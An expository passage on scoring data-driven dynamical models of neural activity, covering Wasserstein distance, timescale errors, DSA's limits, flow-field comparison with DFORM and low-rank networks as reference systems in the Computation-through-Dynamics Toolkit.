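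The Toolkit includes a related score based on the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In the example with two wells, at −1 and 1, a model that spends 90% of its time in one well has 40% of its probability in the wrong place. That probability has to move a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.8. If the model never visits one well, the Wasserstein distance is 1, whereas the divergence is infinite. Versteeg and colleagues project the observed and predicted activity into a common space with few dimensions, divide the distance in each dimension by the range of the data, and average the results.

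This score needs only observed and predicted activity, so it can be used on real recordings. In the three-bit memory experiment, it generally tracked reconstruction and, like other scores based on predicted rates, failed to detect features the models had invented. It is therefore useful for checking long-run predictions but adds little to co-smoothing for detecting surplus dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues see timing scores as a natural next addition to the Toolkit, for example agreement between power spectra.

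### Timescales in a click-counting task

The Princeton senior thesis on counting clicks, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, also found a problem with speed. It extended the Toolkit's analysis to the fixed points and timescales of both the task-trained networks and the models fitted to them, and showed that a model can fit the data with the wrong timescales. It does not establish how common this is, because it is student work on a single task.

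The thesis also reports that DSA was robust across models. But a DSA distance can be small even when timescales are badly wrong, because it measures differences between matrix entries. Eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.99 differ by only 0.009, although they correspond to memories of about 1,000 and 100 time bins. Eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.4 differ by more than ten times as much, but both correspond to memories that last only a few bins. For a circuit that accumulates evidence, a researcher should convert the slowest eigenvalues into time constants and compare those separately.

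### Comparing whole flow fields

A flow field gives the direction and speed of change at every state. Comparing the true field with the fitted one would test f itself. In the one-variable system, the change per step without input is −0.1x, −0.5x or −x, depending on the model, so the models differ at every state except zero. Versteeg and colleagues want a score based on this comparison because noise in the observations and variation in the inputs can distort scores based on trajectories and rates.

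The fields first have to be in the same coordinates. If w = φ(z) and H is the Jacobian of φ, the chain rule gives dw/dt = H·f(z), so two equivalent fields must satisfy

F(φ(z)) = H(z)·f(z).

*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) introduces DFORM, which aligns the vector fields of two models directly, without simulated trajectories, so it can compare models that receive no input. DFORM requires the equations of both systems, so it can compare a fitted model with a simulated circuit or another fitted model, but not with a brain.

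Versteeg and colleagues say that direct comparison is not straightforward for the GRUs that generate most of the Toolkit's data. One reason is that a GRU usually has many more state variables than the model fitted to it, and no smooth invertible φ connects spaces of different dimensions. Projecting the GRU onto a few dimensions does not always solve this. Suppose one variable of a larger network follows z₁(t+1) = 0.9·z₁(t) + z₂(t). From z₁ = 1, the next value is 0.9 if z₂ is 0 and 1.4 if z₂ is 0.5. A plot of z₁ alone would therefore need two different arrows at z₁ = 1.

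Low-rank networks avoid this problem, and Versteeg and colleagues suggest them as known systems for this purpose. Without input, such a network follows dz/dt = −z + M·Nᵀtanh(z), where M and N have only a few columns. Once the activity has settled into the space spanned by the columns of M, it has the form z = Mκ, and

dκ/dt = −κ + Nᵀtanh(Mκ).

This is a complete flow field in the few variables κ, and a researcher can evaluate it anywhere. The Toolkit can also train small neural ODEs to perform a task, and a researcher can evaluate their flow fields in the same way.

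Even then, the comparison should give most weight to states that the recorded activity visits. Averaging the error over all of state space would penalize a model for dynamics that its data could not determine, such as those near the Rössler system's distant fixed point.
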